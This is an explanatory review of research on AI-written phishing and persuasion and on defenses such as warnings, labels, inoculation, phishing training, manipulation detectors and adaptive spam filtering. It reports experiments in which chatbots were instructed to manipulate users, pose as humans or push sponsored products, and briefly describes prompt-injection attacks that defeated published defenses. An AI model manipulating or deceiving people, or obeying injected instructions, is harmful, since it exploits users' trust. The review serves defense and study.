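Phishing experiments usually count how many recipients click on a link. In an early trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), people clicked on links in 30–44% of emails written by GPT-4 and 69–79% of emails that humans designed using a method based on psychology. A year later, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that searched the web for information about each target and wrote a personal email, a technique known as spear phishing. The AI's emails and those written by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

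That result was weak evidence that AI had equalled human experts. The trial had 101 participants in four groups, so each 54% click rate was uncertain by about 20 points either way. The AI wrote a separate email for every target, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. Participants had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", which may have made them more likely to click. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates, so it isn't independent confirmation.

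A much larger trial had different results. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested emails on about 7,700 people at a university as part of the university's security training. About 4% of recipients clicked on generic emails, whether a human or an AI had written them. For personalized emails, the rate was 10.0% when an AI wrote them and 24.2% when humans did, though only 100 people received the human-written ones.

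| Trial | Generic emails | AI emails | Emails by skilled humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | about 4% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The rows differ in participants, emails and models, so they don't show a trend over time. Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that a criminal could run privately, and they expect better models to do better.

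Even so, the AI was far cheaper. Each of its emails cost about 3 cents, so at a 10% click rate an attacker would pay about 30 cents per click. The humans took nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails and got 24 clicks, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. An attacker who wants one particular executive might still prefer the human, but one who will settle for any account at a large organization would do better with the AI.

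Personal information more than doubled the click rate in this experiment, although it added almost nothing to political persuasion. Someone in a political chat has already agreed to listen, while a phishing email has to persuade a busy stranger that it concerns them, which is easier when the sender knows the name of their research project. But the people with the most information online were the least likely to click, perhaps because the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails.

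### Long relationships, high stakes and deception

Most of these experiments involved a single conversation between strangers. A friend, a doctor or an online partner has time to build trust, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their AI's advantage might not extend to persuaders the listener already knows. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI would accumulate or whether each conversation would become less persuasive.

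Gressel and colleagues ran a small study of how an AI handles a longer relationship. For a week, 22 people texted with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was an AI. They came to trust the AI more than the human. When each partner asked them to install an app, 46% (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human. Some participants briefly suspected that they were texting with an AI but accepted its excuses. For example, when it forgot a name, it could apologize for being forgetful.

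A real romance scam can last for months, though, and its victims aren't paid to reply. The participants had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment couldn't show how many would have lost interest. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes longer studies by the UK AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. That suggests attachment can grow over time, but people who are attached may not be willing to hand over money or a password.

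The stakes were also low. A person deciding what to do with a £1 bonus has little reason to call a friend or wait a day before deciding. Maynard expects people to be more careful when a decision is plainly important, which would mean these experiments overestimate the danger. But fear and urgency could also make people less careful, and high stakes didn't protect the Philipps. We can also learn little from average effects about the few people who are far easier to influence than everyone else.

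Researchers have studied deliberate manipulation less than open argument. When Akbulut and colleagues told a model to use manipulative tactics in conversations about public policy, the tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% when they gave it a hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate. Using the tactics more often mostly did not make the model more successful, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief.

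This is mildly encouraging, but a chatbot that makes someone feel guilty about a policy is very different from one that poses as their son for three weeks. For ethical reasons, Czybik and colleagues ended their deception at a click and Gressel and colleagues ended theirs at a harmless app, so neither trial shows how many people would have gone on to give up a password or their savings.

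## Experiments on defenses against AI persuasion

Most participants in experiments on AI persuasion had no help resisting it. Other experiments have given participants a warning, a label, some training or a program that watches the conversation, then measured how much this reduced the persuader's effect. Several of these defenses work, at least in the short term. Whether they would still work against a better persuader is less clear, because hardly any studies have tested the same defense against both weak and strong persuaders, though research on phishing training comes closest.

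### Warning people about a motive

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate, in which case it may give only one side of an issue.

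In the first experiment, 1,992 people talked to GPT-4.1 about housing policy, and the model used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Both models had instructions to change participants' minds.

Across the two experiments, people who read the warning changed their attitudes 48.1% less than people who didn't (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue for, but this gave them no detectable extra protection. The warning lowered general trust in AI by less than one point out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. This is encouraging because distrusting all AI has drawbacks. But Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also makes people resist true and useful arguments.

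In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI shifted opinions by 13.9 points. If the warning had cut that by 48.1%, about 7.2 points would have remained:

13.9 × (1 − 0.481) ≈ 7.2

Ordinary people who had done well in an online persuasion contest had the same effect on listeners who received no warning. This calculation combines two studies with different models, issues and participants, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

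The calculation also assumes that the warning removes the same share of any effect, large or small. Orchinik and Rand also averaged their results in points, and by that measure the warning removed 2.06 points. If it always removes about two points, a 13.9-point effect would fall only to 11.8, and the warning would matter less as persuaders improved. If it always removes about half the effect, it stays useful, but a persuader 1.9 times as strong as today's would move warned people as far as today's persuader moves unwarned people. The percentage cut didn't vary detectably between topics or experiments, which slightly favors a fixed share, but most of the topic groups were small.

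Using two models doesn't settle the matter, because the topics and questions changed along with the model. Neither model had instructions to counter the warning. A model with such instructions might agree that AI can be biased, then offer to go through "both sides".

### Labels that disclose only the author

The European Union's AI Act requires a simpler disclosure, a label on AI-generated content. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

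The messages changed opinions by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but it had no detectable effect on how much their opinions changed. The gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the most favorable end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. However, the word "expert" in the label may have given the AI some authority, and the data are from 2024, when people knew less about AI.

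Other research on labels is mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily predict how much it will persuade them.

Labels seem to have more effect on images than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A picture of a flood is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, so learning that AI made it removes that evidence, whereas the quality of an argument for paying student-athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

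This may be why disclosing a motive can work where disclosing an author doesn't. A label identifies who wrote the text but gives readers no reason to think anything is missing from it. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on persuasion knowledge theory, the idea that people resist when they recognize that someone is trying to persuade them. Maynard's point that an AI assistant has no visible stake that would make people doubt it also fits this explanation. But the comparison is indirect, because one study used a single message and the other a conversation, and neither tested both kinds of disclosure.

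Disclosing a motive doesn't always help much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book to receive. On an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, little better than chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. When people were warned in advance and each promoted book was labeled "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, and the drop could be due to chance.

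One possible explanation is that the political models argued against a view the participant already held, so a warned person could keep that view. Someone choosing among unfamiliar books has no existing view to keep, and a sponsored book may still be a good one. If this is right, warnings will protect settled opinions better than new decisions, such as whether to trust an investment platform one has just heard of.

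### Inoculation

Inoculation exposes people to a weakened form of a manipulative tactic so that they resist it later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that ran 90-second videos as YouTube ads, showing about 5.4 million people mild examples of tactics such as scapegoating and false choices. The paper also cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which the resistance carried over to arguments that the inoculation hadn't covered. That would help against AI, which can keep producing new arguments.

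Inoculation has a modest average benefit. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations. The average inoculated person would find misinformation about as believable as someone at the 36th percentile of the uninoculated group. Inoculation also made real information seem slightly more credible, but it had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share misinformation.

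Researchers have argued over whether inoculated people get better at telling true from false or just become more suspicious. Suppose someone sees 100 true headlines and 100 false ones, and believes 80 of the true and 40 of the false. After a useful inoculation, they might still believe 80 of the true but only 20 of the false. If they only became more suspicious, they might believe 60 of the true and 20 of the false. These two outcomes would look the same in an experiment that used only false headlines.

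According to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, two analyses found that inoculation only made people more suspicious in general, and supporters of inoculation then reanalyzed 33 of their own experiments. That reanalysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), covered about 37,000 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable content from manipulative content. Some real improvement seems likely, since this is the larger body of evidence.

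Inoculation may not help against a good AI persuader, because it usually teaches people to notice tricks, such as emotional language or a false choice. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, which don't look like tricks. Someone who has learned to spot scapegoating may have no defense against a polite, well-informed persuader that leaves out important facts.

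### Phishing training in a hospital system

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, for eight months. Each month the organization sent every employee a fake phishing email. Employees who clicked on the link saw a training page, except those in a control group, who saw an ordinary error message.

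On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The benefit varied a lot between emails. These are five of the ten, with the results of four types of training averaged together:

| Subject of the email | Clicks in the control group | Clicks in the trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
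| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training cut clicks by two thirds for the email about a login problem, but by only about 1% for the one about vacation policy, which fooled the most people. Training wasn't always more effective against less persuasive emails, since it also didn't help with the password email, which fooled few people. Still, an attacker who switched from the login email to the vacation email would gain far more clicks than the training had prevented.

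One problem was that few employees absorbed the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who received one but didn't finish it, though they may have been more careful to begin with. People also forget what they learn. In earlier research that Ho and colleagues review, scores on security quizzes returned to their pre-training level after four or five months, and after one month in one study.

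Small benefits also matter less when the attacker can keep trying. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Suppose each email has a 10% chance of fooling a given employee, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is then 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If training lowers the chance for each email to 8.3%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 50%.

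### Alerts during the conversation

People have to remember their training when someone tries to manipulate them, whereas software can intervene during the attempt. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot. They scripted the chatbot to send ten manipulative messages, including flattery, invented memories, and a glowing description of a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative.

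They divided the participants into five groups of 30:

| Defense | How often people followed the slanted suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Live alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss made a statistically clear difference. In that group 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of the people who had no defense. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best, but it brought no detectable gain.

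Participants could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted manipulations. People who saw the dismissible alerts reported no more manipulation than anyone else, so the alerts changed what people did without making them noticeably better at recognizing manipulation. It's an advantage if a defense works even when people don't understand the manipulation, but the result doesn't show how the alerts worked. Alerts shown at random might also have made people warier, but the experiment didn't test this.

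*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a test of a tool that labels a chatbot's manipulation during the conversation. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags under its messages named the kind of pressure it was using, and clicking a tag showed the exact phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.30 points in the chatbot's direction without the tool and 3.30 points with it, a 78% reduction.

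The tool took its tags directly from the plan the chatbot made before writing each reply, which ordinary users couldn't count on having. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier barely agreed with human judges. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored between 0.01 and 0.11, and the two judges scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, which a determined manipulator wouldn't do. The 78% is therefore best read as what accurate alerts could achieve against a fairly restrained chatbot.

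Poonsiriwong and colleagues' classifier did much better, matching the script on 92% of messages in advance tests and about 80% during the experiment. Its task was probably easier. A chatbot's claim to remember the smell of the bread in Paris is easy to catch, while the DISARM researchers had made their chatbot subtler after early testers noticed the manipulation without help. This suggests that detectors do worse as manipulation gets subtler.

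However, persuaders may be less effective when they are subtle. When Salvi and colleagues told their bookselling chatbot to hide its intent, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. A detector that catches only blatant manipulation could still help by forcing persuaders to be subtler.

### Getting used to alerts

Both tools worked in a single session with first-time users. With repetition, people stop paying attention to alerts, which security researchers call habituation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that changing an alert's appearance slows habituation, and that people disregard alerts more when the alerts interrupt a task.

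False alarms probably make habituation worse, and they would be much more common in daily life than in the experiment. Measured against the script, the classifier in the dismissible-alert group caught about 87% of the manipulative messages and wrongly flagged about 23% of the others. Since 10 of the 28 messages were manipulative, roughly two in three alerts were correct. If only one message in a hundred were manipulative, the same classifier would raise about 9 correct alerts and 224 false ones per 1,000 messages. A user who learned to ignore the alerts would then be right about 96% of the time.

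Orchinik and Rand's warning could become less effective in the same way. Their study didn't test for this, because participants read the warning only once, before one conversation. The hospital trial offers slight evidence against fatigue. Employees who had landed on a training page before completed it about as often as those landing on one for the first time (24% versus 23%). But the first-time rate was already so low that it had little room to fall.

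### Whether defenses improve along with the models

Unlike a warning with fixed wording, a detector can run on a newer model, so the progress that produces better persuaders should produce better detectors too. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. It tested how well several models could find 23 persuasion tactics in synthetic text. GPT-4 was much better than small open models at finding complex tactics such as appeals to fear. Several models had great difficulty with red herrings, which change the subject. All of these models are now old, and the tests didn't measure whether better detection protects anyone.

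Better models won't remove every obstacle to detecting manipulation. If human judges can't agree on which messages are manipulative, a detector has no clear standard to learn from. Privacy is another obstacle, because a detector has to read everything the user types. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, so they want detectors to run on the user's own device. That would probably require a smaller model than the one doing the persuading.

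Selective facts are even harder to defend against, because each claim may be true while the persuader leaves out others that matter. An assistant that supplied the missing arguments might be more useful here than an alarm. A model that can find the strongest case for one side can presumably find it for the other, so this defense could improve at about the same rate as the attack. None of these experiments tested this defense. Users would also have to want to hear the other side and trust whoever runs the assistant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues raise the same concern about trust with their own dog, since a company with a product to sell could use a similar tool to steer people.

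## What happens to filters and detectors when attackers adapt

Few of the persuaders in these experiments could study the defense and look for a way around it. Spammers and scammers do this routinely, so a filter can perform much worse on new messages than on the older ones it was tested on.

Security researchers distinguish two kinds of test. A static evaluation runs the defense against a fixed set of attacks, usually ones people have already used. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker sees which attempts fail and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

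### How a filter that catches 95% can stop almost nothing

Suppose a filter catches 95% of a large collection of known scam messages. A scammer gets an AI to write 1,000 versions of a new message and sends them all to a test account. The filter catches 950. The scammer sends the other 50 to a million people. The filter would still score 95% on its original test, but it catches none of the million messages until someone updates it.

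A better filter makes the scammer search for longer. If it catches a share *k* of new versions, the scammer has to write 1/(1 − *k*) of them on average to find one that gets through. If each version costs *c* to write and test, and the scammer can send *n* copies before the filter learns to catch it, the search adds this much to the cost of each copy:

*c* / ((1 − *k*)*n*)

At 1p per version, the numbers are:

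| Share of new versions caught | Versions needed to find one that passes | Added cost per copy if the filter learns after 100,000 copies | Added cost per copy if it learns after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 0.0002p | 0.2p |
| 99% | 100 | 0.001p | 1p |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.01p | 10p |

Raising the share of messages a filter blocks from 95% to 99.9% means an attacker needs fifty times as many attempts for each copy delivered. If the filter learns to block a successful message after 100 copies instead of 100,000, the attacker needs a thousand times as many. A static test doesn't measure how quickly the filter learns.

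The example assumes that the scammer can find out what got through, but defenders can make that harder. In *The War Against Spam*, the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen noted that spammers regularly test whether their messages arrive. Sorting Gmail's spam folder by how much each message resembled spam would have helped users find wanted mail there, but would also have helped spammers.

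### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats filtering as a game between a classifier, which sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and an adversary who wants spam to pass as legitimate. The classifier loses more by blocking a legitimate message than by letting spam through. The adversary gains when a spam message passes but loses something with each change made to disguise it, so the disguise is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the total loss. The adversary also can't change a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

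They tested this on 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter classified each message by its words. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to a message. An improved filter accounted for this by working out which spam messages the spammer might have disguised to produce the one it received.

| Filter and spammer | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
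|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no disguise | 94 of 481 | 2 of 2,412 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Improved filter, added words | 93 | 0 |

The ordinary filter caught 80% of the spam in a static test and none of it once the spammer adapted. A filter designed to account for the spammer's adaptation brought detection back to 80%. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the improved filter recovered only part of the loss, missing 164 spam messages compared with the ordinary filter's 408.

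The improved filter did so well partly because the spammer had no chance to respond to it. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The spammer added whichever words looked most innocent, and the filter learned that they now appeared in spam. The spammer then dropped those words, so they began to look innocent again.

This model assumes that each side knows everything about the other. Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), but they also showed that an attacker could learn enough about simple filters to attack them effectively.

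### The record of email spam

The first spam filters used rules to recognize specific features of spam, such as a suspicious phrase. Statistical filters replaced many of these rules with word counts. Graham, in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002), gives the example of the word "cash" appearing in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones. Judged by that word alone, the probability that a message is spam is

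0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006) ≈ 97%

The filter then combines the probabilities for many words. Graham, a programmer, reported in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no real mail. A year later, spammers were writing messages to beat such filters, but Graham found in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that his filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam.

This is much better than the ordinary filter did in the simulation. One likely reason is that such a filter learns from its user's own mail, so a spammer can't know which words it treats as signs of legitimate mail. Drongos get similar protection from cuckoos because each female lays eggs with her own markings.

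By February 2005, spam made up about 90% of all email, according to estimates that Ramachandran and Feamster cite in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*. They point out that spammers can easily change a message's content, while the people who maintain filters have to keep updating them.

Around 2007, Gmail filtered spam using handwritten rules, machine-learned rules and checks on the sender. Taylor and colleagues wrote that when spammers targeted a particular bank's customers, the content and source of the messages could change every hour. Gmail relied on users to report new spam, but many rarely did. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a carelessly designed system could count the missing reports as evidence that the message is legitimate.

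Google added a neural network, a more flexible kind of learned model, to catch spam that could pass for wanted mail. Google (2015) said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. By early 2019, newer models were blocking an extra 100 million spam messages a day, according to TechRadar's *Google blocked 100m spam Gmail messages using AI*. In 2023, Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* said Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. Up to about 15 million a day could still get through. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, online in August 2026, repeats the percentage and gives a rate of nearly 10 million messages a minute, or 14.4 billion a day.

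These are the company's own figures, and they measure different things. If 900 of every 1,000 messages are spam, a filter that stops 99.9% of the spam lets 0.9 spam messages through alongside 100 real ones, so spam makes up about 0.9% of the inbox. To get that below 0.1%, as Google reported in 2015, the filter would have to stop about 99.99%. Neither figure can include a deceptive message that nobody ever recognizes. A scam that a language model writes for one person would barely change either figure, even if it cost that person their savings.

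Filters can keep working after attackers adapt. Gmail's filters have kept up with bulk spam for two decades because Google keeps changing them. Google says that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from day to day, so the filters have to change quickly.

### Why checks on the sender last longer

A reputation system records how much spam comes from each source, such as a domain (the part of an email address after the @). Authentication checks whether a message came from the domain in its sender address. Neither depends on the message's content, so better writing doesn't help the sender get past them.

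Spammers can authenticate their mail too. A column in eWeek argued that this helps defenders, because authentication gives each spammer a stable identity that can acquire a bad reputation. A spammer can rewrite a message in seconds, but a good reputation takes time to build and a single campaign can ruin it. In *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, Ramachandran makes a similar argument about patterns in how spam travels across the internet. Most spam came from networks of hijacked computers, and a single computer in such a network can't easily behave differently from the rest.

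Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75%. In 2024 it introduced stricter rules for senders of more than 5,000 messages a day. That October, tech360.tv reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer during the year. Some of those messages probably came from honest companies that had set up their email badly, so these figures don't show how much fraud the rules prevented.

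Attackers adapted to these checks too. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers opening thousands of accounts with reputable free email services, so that their mail would be authenticated and come from a trusted domain. The spammers got people to solve the puzzles meant to keep automated programs out. But Taylor and colleagues call this evolution slow compared with the hourly changes in content. Reputation is also little help against a fraudster who sends a few careful messages from an ordinary account, because the account has no bad record.

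### The banks behind the spam

A spammer also has to collect money, and the means of doing so turned out to be much harder to change than the text of an email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) examined nearly a billion web links from three months of spam advertising medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They also placed more than 100 orders to find out which companies were involved in each sale. One advertisement for Viagra led to a website with a Russian domain registration, hosted on a machine in Brazil. A bank in Azerbaijan took the payment, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

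Most of this chain was easy to replace. A new domain could cost less than $1, and thousands of companies could host a website. But just three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods the spam advertised. Few banks would knowingly accept such customers, and opening a new account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that banks that issue cards to Western customers could refuse certain payments to the sellers' banks, and could update their list of these banks faster than sellers could find new ones.

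Card networks and brand owners soon began something similar. They bought goods from the sellers, traced the accounts that received the money and complained to the banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales networks for two years and recorded what happened to the next order after a network stopped using an account:

| Next order | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
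|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mainly forced sellers to find another bank, and only slightly more orders failed. But moving was expensive, because banks held back part of the sellers' income as security, and sellers often lost that money when they left, in many cases more than $1 million. Sellers of pirated software suffered most. A software manufacturer pursued every new account they opened, and 38% of orders failed after a complaint, compared with 18% otherwise. There were only 16 such accounts, but messages from inside the business support the result, including one participant's remark that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the sellers' term for this software).

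Sellers of medicines tried to identify the test buyers. Some phoned new customers or asked for a copy of their identity card, which also put off real customers. One person who advertised for a network that required photo identification said only about 10% of orders were going through. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers. The attackers adapted to this defense too, but getting around it lost them sales, whereas changing the words in an email takes almost no effort.

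The method worked because these sellers needed card payments from many customers. It would be much less useful against a persuader who wants a vote or a password. The same reasoning can still help if defenders can find something else the persuader needs and can't easily replace, such as the approval of a particular official.

### Detectors of AI-generated text, voices and video

Detectors of AI-written text, cloned voices and deepfakes (realistic fake images or video of real people) usually analyze the content itself. Developers train them on real and synthetic examples, and the detectors learn whatever differences separate the two. A new generator's output may not show the same differences, even if its developers weren't trying to evade detection.

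A voice detector can get worse without anyone attacking it, because scam calls come to use newer voice generators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 90% of clones from the generators in its training data and 60% of clones from newer ones. If newer generators produce 10% of scam calls, it catches 87% overall. Once they produce 80%, it catches 66%, although it still scores 90% on its original test.

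Some changes in the data do little harm. When Dalvi and colleagues trained spam filters on the linguistics mail and tested them on a different collection, the results were only slightly worse. Progress in AI probably harms detectors more, because developers want synthetic speech to sound like real speech and would like to remove any audible difference that a detector relies on.

Other AI-based defenses have done badly in adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 defenses against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that a language model will read, and similar attacks. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defenses, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority. They spent considerable resources, so a casual attacker might do worse. In *Defending against Adaptive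 Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defenses that had looked strong on a fixed test.

These experiments matter here because an AI assistant that screens someone's messages has to read whatever a scammer sends, so the scammer can try to manipulate the assistant instead of its user. They didn't test fake-voice detection or the persuasion of people. The 2026 paper attributes the results partly to defenses that judge each piece of text separately without checking whether the model is still doing what its user asked. For example, an assistant asked to summarize an email has no reason to forward a password, even if the email looks innocent.

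Defenders can also run adaptive tests on their own systems before attackers do. Bono expects this to reduce the attacker's advantage but not remove it. An attacker only has to exploit a weakness, while a defender has to fix it without breaking anything else.

Someone who receives a call about their account most needs to know who is calling, and even a perfect detector would show only how the voice was made. A bank might use a synthetic voice for genuine calls, and a human scammer can use their own voice.

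### Advice that expires and advice that lasts

Some of the rules people follow to avoid scams go out of date, as keyword filters do. "Look for spelling mistakes" is tactic-specific because it depends on how scammers currently work. "Hang up and call back on a number you already know" is tactic-independent because a better story or a more convincing voice doesn't change who answers that number.

An expired rule can be worse than none. Suppose that 80% of scam messages and 10% of real ones contain spelling mistakes, and that someone receives equal numbers of both. Graham's method for the word "cash" gives the probability that a message is a scam. If scammers then start using AI and only 5% of their messages contain mistakes, the probabilities change:

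| Message | Chance of a scam before AI | Chance of a scam after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contains mistakes | 89% | 33% |
| No mistakes | 18% | 51% |

A person who still trusts well-written messages will now be wrong about half the time. Mistakes have become a sign that a message is real, since honest people still make them. Advice to listen for a robotic voice or look for strange hands in a picture could become misleading in the same way. Inoculation may last longer if it teaches people to recognize broader tactics, such as creating urgency, but it still works only when scammers use those tactics.

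Calling back to verify a request works only if the person makes the call, so a scammer may say that there is no time or that the bank's own staff are under suspicion. A company can make its employees harder to talk out of calling by building the call into a procedure, such as refusing to change a supplier's bank details until an employee has called the number already on file.

Calling back also checks only who someone is. A romance scam victim may have called the same number every day for months, and the person who answers is the one they have been talking to. A second opinion from someone the scammer didn't choose would be more useful, as would a limit on how much money the victim can send. When an AI assistant gives slanted advice under its own name, there is no one to call back. Its users would have to compare the advice with a source that doesn't depend on the same model.

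## Payment card and bank fraud since 2004

Payment fraud has a longer and more detailed record than most kinds of manipulation, because each loss is a sum of money that somebody wants back. In Britain the record starts before most shops could read chip cards, so it shows how criminals responded to this major structural defense over two decades. Most of the recent figures come from UK Finance, which represents the banks. It therefore has good data, but also an interest in showing that banks protect their customers well and that other industries should do more.

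### How chips made cards hard to copy

The data on a payment card's magnetic stripe doesn't change between uses. A criminal can record the data with a cheap reader, perhaps one hidden in the slot of a cash machine, and write it onto a blank card. A terminal that reads only the stripe can't distinguish the copy from the original.

A card's chip uses a secret key to calculate a new code for each transaction. Someone who records the code can't use it for another purchase, and the key is very hard to extract. British banks also required customers to enter a PIN, so a thief couldn't easily use a stolen card.

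None of this helped in a shop with an old terminal, and merchants had little reason to buy new ones. *Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012) explains that merchants would have paid for most of the equipment, while most of the savings would have gone to the banks that issued the cards. The card networks therefore introduced a liability shift. From July 2005, the merchant bore the loss instead of the bank if a criminal misused a chip card in a shop and a new terminal would have prevented it. By the end of August 2006, customers were confirming 99.8% of chip transactions with a PIN.

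### Where card fraud went

The table gives annual losses on British cards in millions of pounds. The 2004 figures come from The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m*, the 2010 figures from King's 2012 paper and King's *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (2019), and the rest from UK Finance. Remote purchase fraud is the use of stolen card details online, by phone or by mail.

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2010 | 2018 | 2025 |
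|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 47.6 | 16.3 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 44.2 | 95.1 | 109.8 |
| Remote purchases | 150.8 | about 226 | 506.4 | 423.5 |
| All card fraud | about 505 | 365.2 | 671.4 | 594.9 |

Counterfeit losses fell by 96% over the period, but not steadily. Chip cards still had a magnetic stripe so that customers could pay in countries without chip terminals. Criminals copied the stripes and used the copies abroad, and counterfeit losses rose sharply in 2007 and 2008. They fell again as more countries adopted chips. The United States hadn't yet adopted them, and its share of overseas losses on British cards grew from 14% in 2005 to 23% in 2010.

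That was clearly displacement. The rise in remote purchase fraud is harder to interpret, and people were already arguing about its cause when chip cards were new. Early Warning, an online anti-fraud organization, told The Register that chip and PIN would merely move fraud onto the internet. APACS, then the banks' trade body, said remote fraud was growing because more businesses were taking orders online and by phone.

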